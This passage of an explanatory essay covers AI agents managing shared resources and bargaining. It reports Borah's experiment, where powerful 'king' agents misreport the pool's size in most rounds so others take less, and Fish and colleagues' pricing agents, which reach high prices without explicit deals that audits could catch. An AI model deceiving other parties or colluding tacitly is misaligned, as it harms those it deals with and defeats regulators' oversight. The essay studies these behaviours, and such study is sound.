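Across all eleven models Borah tested, survival fell by an average of 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with an informed king. Among the six models in the table, informed kings misreported the pool in 108 of 115 rounds. Most of these models understated its size, which encouraged the others to take less.

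The kings usually hurt themselves too. With GPT-4o-mini, groups of four equal agents averaged a total score of 1,032, or 258 per agent. Groups with a king averaged a total of only 42, so even the king did far worse. Yet in a separate test, the same model chose a sustainable amount every time. Replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral names made little difference for the two models Borah checked, so the agents probably weren't just acting out a familiar role.

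Limiting the most powerful agent can make a large difference. With GPT-5, the pool survived every run with a boss and none with a king. The experiment was small, though, and the weaker agents couldn't talk, punish the leader or form a coalition. Those options might have protected them.

### Who owns what at the start

Even when agents manage a resource well, the benefits may go to only a few of them. If one of the ten agents in the running example owned the server, it could take 60 units and collect the full 3,600. The other nine would get nothing, although each got 119 in the original trap. Economists would still call the result efficient, because no further deal could make one agent better off without making another worse off.

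Starting rights can also determine whether harm occurs. Suppose a factory would earn $1,000 by polluting a stream. A farmer would want at least $2,000 to accept the damage, but has only $300. If the farmer has a right to clean water, the factory won't pay $2,000 to pollute, and the stream stays clean. If the factory has a right to pollute, the farmer can't afford the $1,000 or more it would take to stop it. Economists would call both outcomes efficient, because neither leaves a deal that the factory and the farmer would both accept.

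People without agents might not receive any offer. Suppose residents of one street charge trucks $2 for polluting their air, while residents of a second street have no agents and charge nothing. If taking the second street adds only $1 to the cost of the trip, trucks will go that way. Residents of the first street get cleaner air, and residents of the second get the fumes and no payment. If residents of both streets charged $2, the trucks would use the first street and pay its residents.

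### What the optimists' remedies require

Krier proposes that governments or charities provide basic agents to people who can't afford them, much as public defenders represent people in court. Support would be most generous for matters such as healthcare and democratic decisions. He expects the cost to fall as the technology spreads, and notes that a billionaire's phone works no better than anyone else's.

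For this to work, the free agents must be competent and loyal to the people they represent. Even then, the farmer with an excellent agent has only $300. Krier also suggests giving everyone a basic allowance of computing credits to spend as they like. This would help only if the allowance were large enough to affect negotiations.

His second safeguard is openness. A billionaire who wants to close a public beach for a party would have to make a public, auditable offer to everyone who would lose access. This would make it harder to ignore people or secretly bribe an official, provided someone checks the offers and can act on what they find.

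Openness is less helpful against collusion. Fish and colleagues' agents reached high prices without making each other any offers, so an audit would have found no deal. Publishing prices might even help sellers collude, because it would give them all the same data. Keppo and colleagues found that unequal access to competitors' past prices reduced the excess from 22% to 7%. Regulators could instead see the full record while sellers see less of it.

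Competition law could be one of the legal limits that Krier would place on agents, but a violation may be hard to prove when no person intended one. A shopkeeper might ask a chatbot whether it would collude, get a reassuring answer, and then use it to set prices that turn out to be collusive. Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Firms would therefore need to monitor what their agents do, and regulators would need a way to detect collusion from market results.

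None of these measures settles who should start with which rights. Krier trusts democratic politics with that choice, though he describes today's political systems as slow, captured and dysfunctional. He hopes agents will help fix them by representing citizens between elections. That reform would have to come early, because people who begin without rights or money have little to bargain with.
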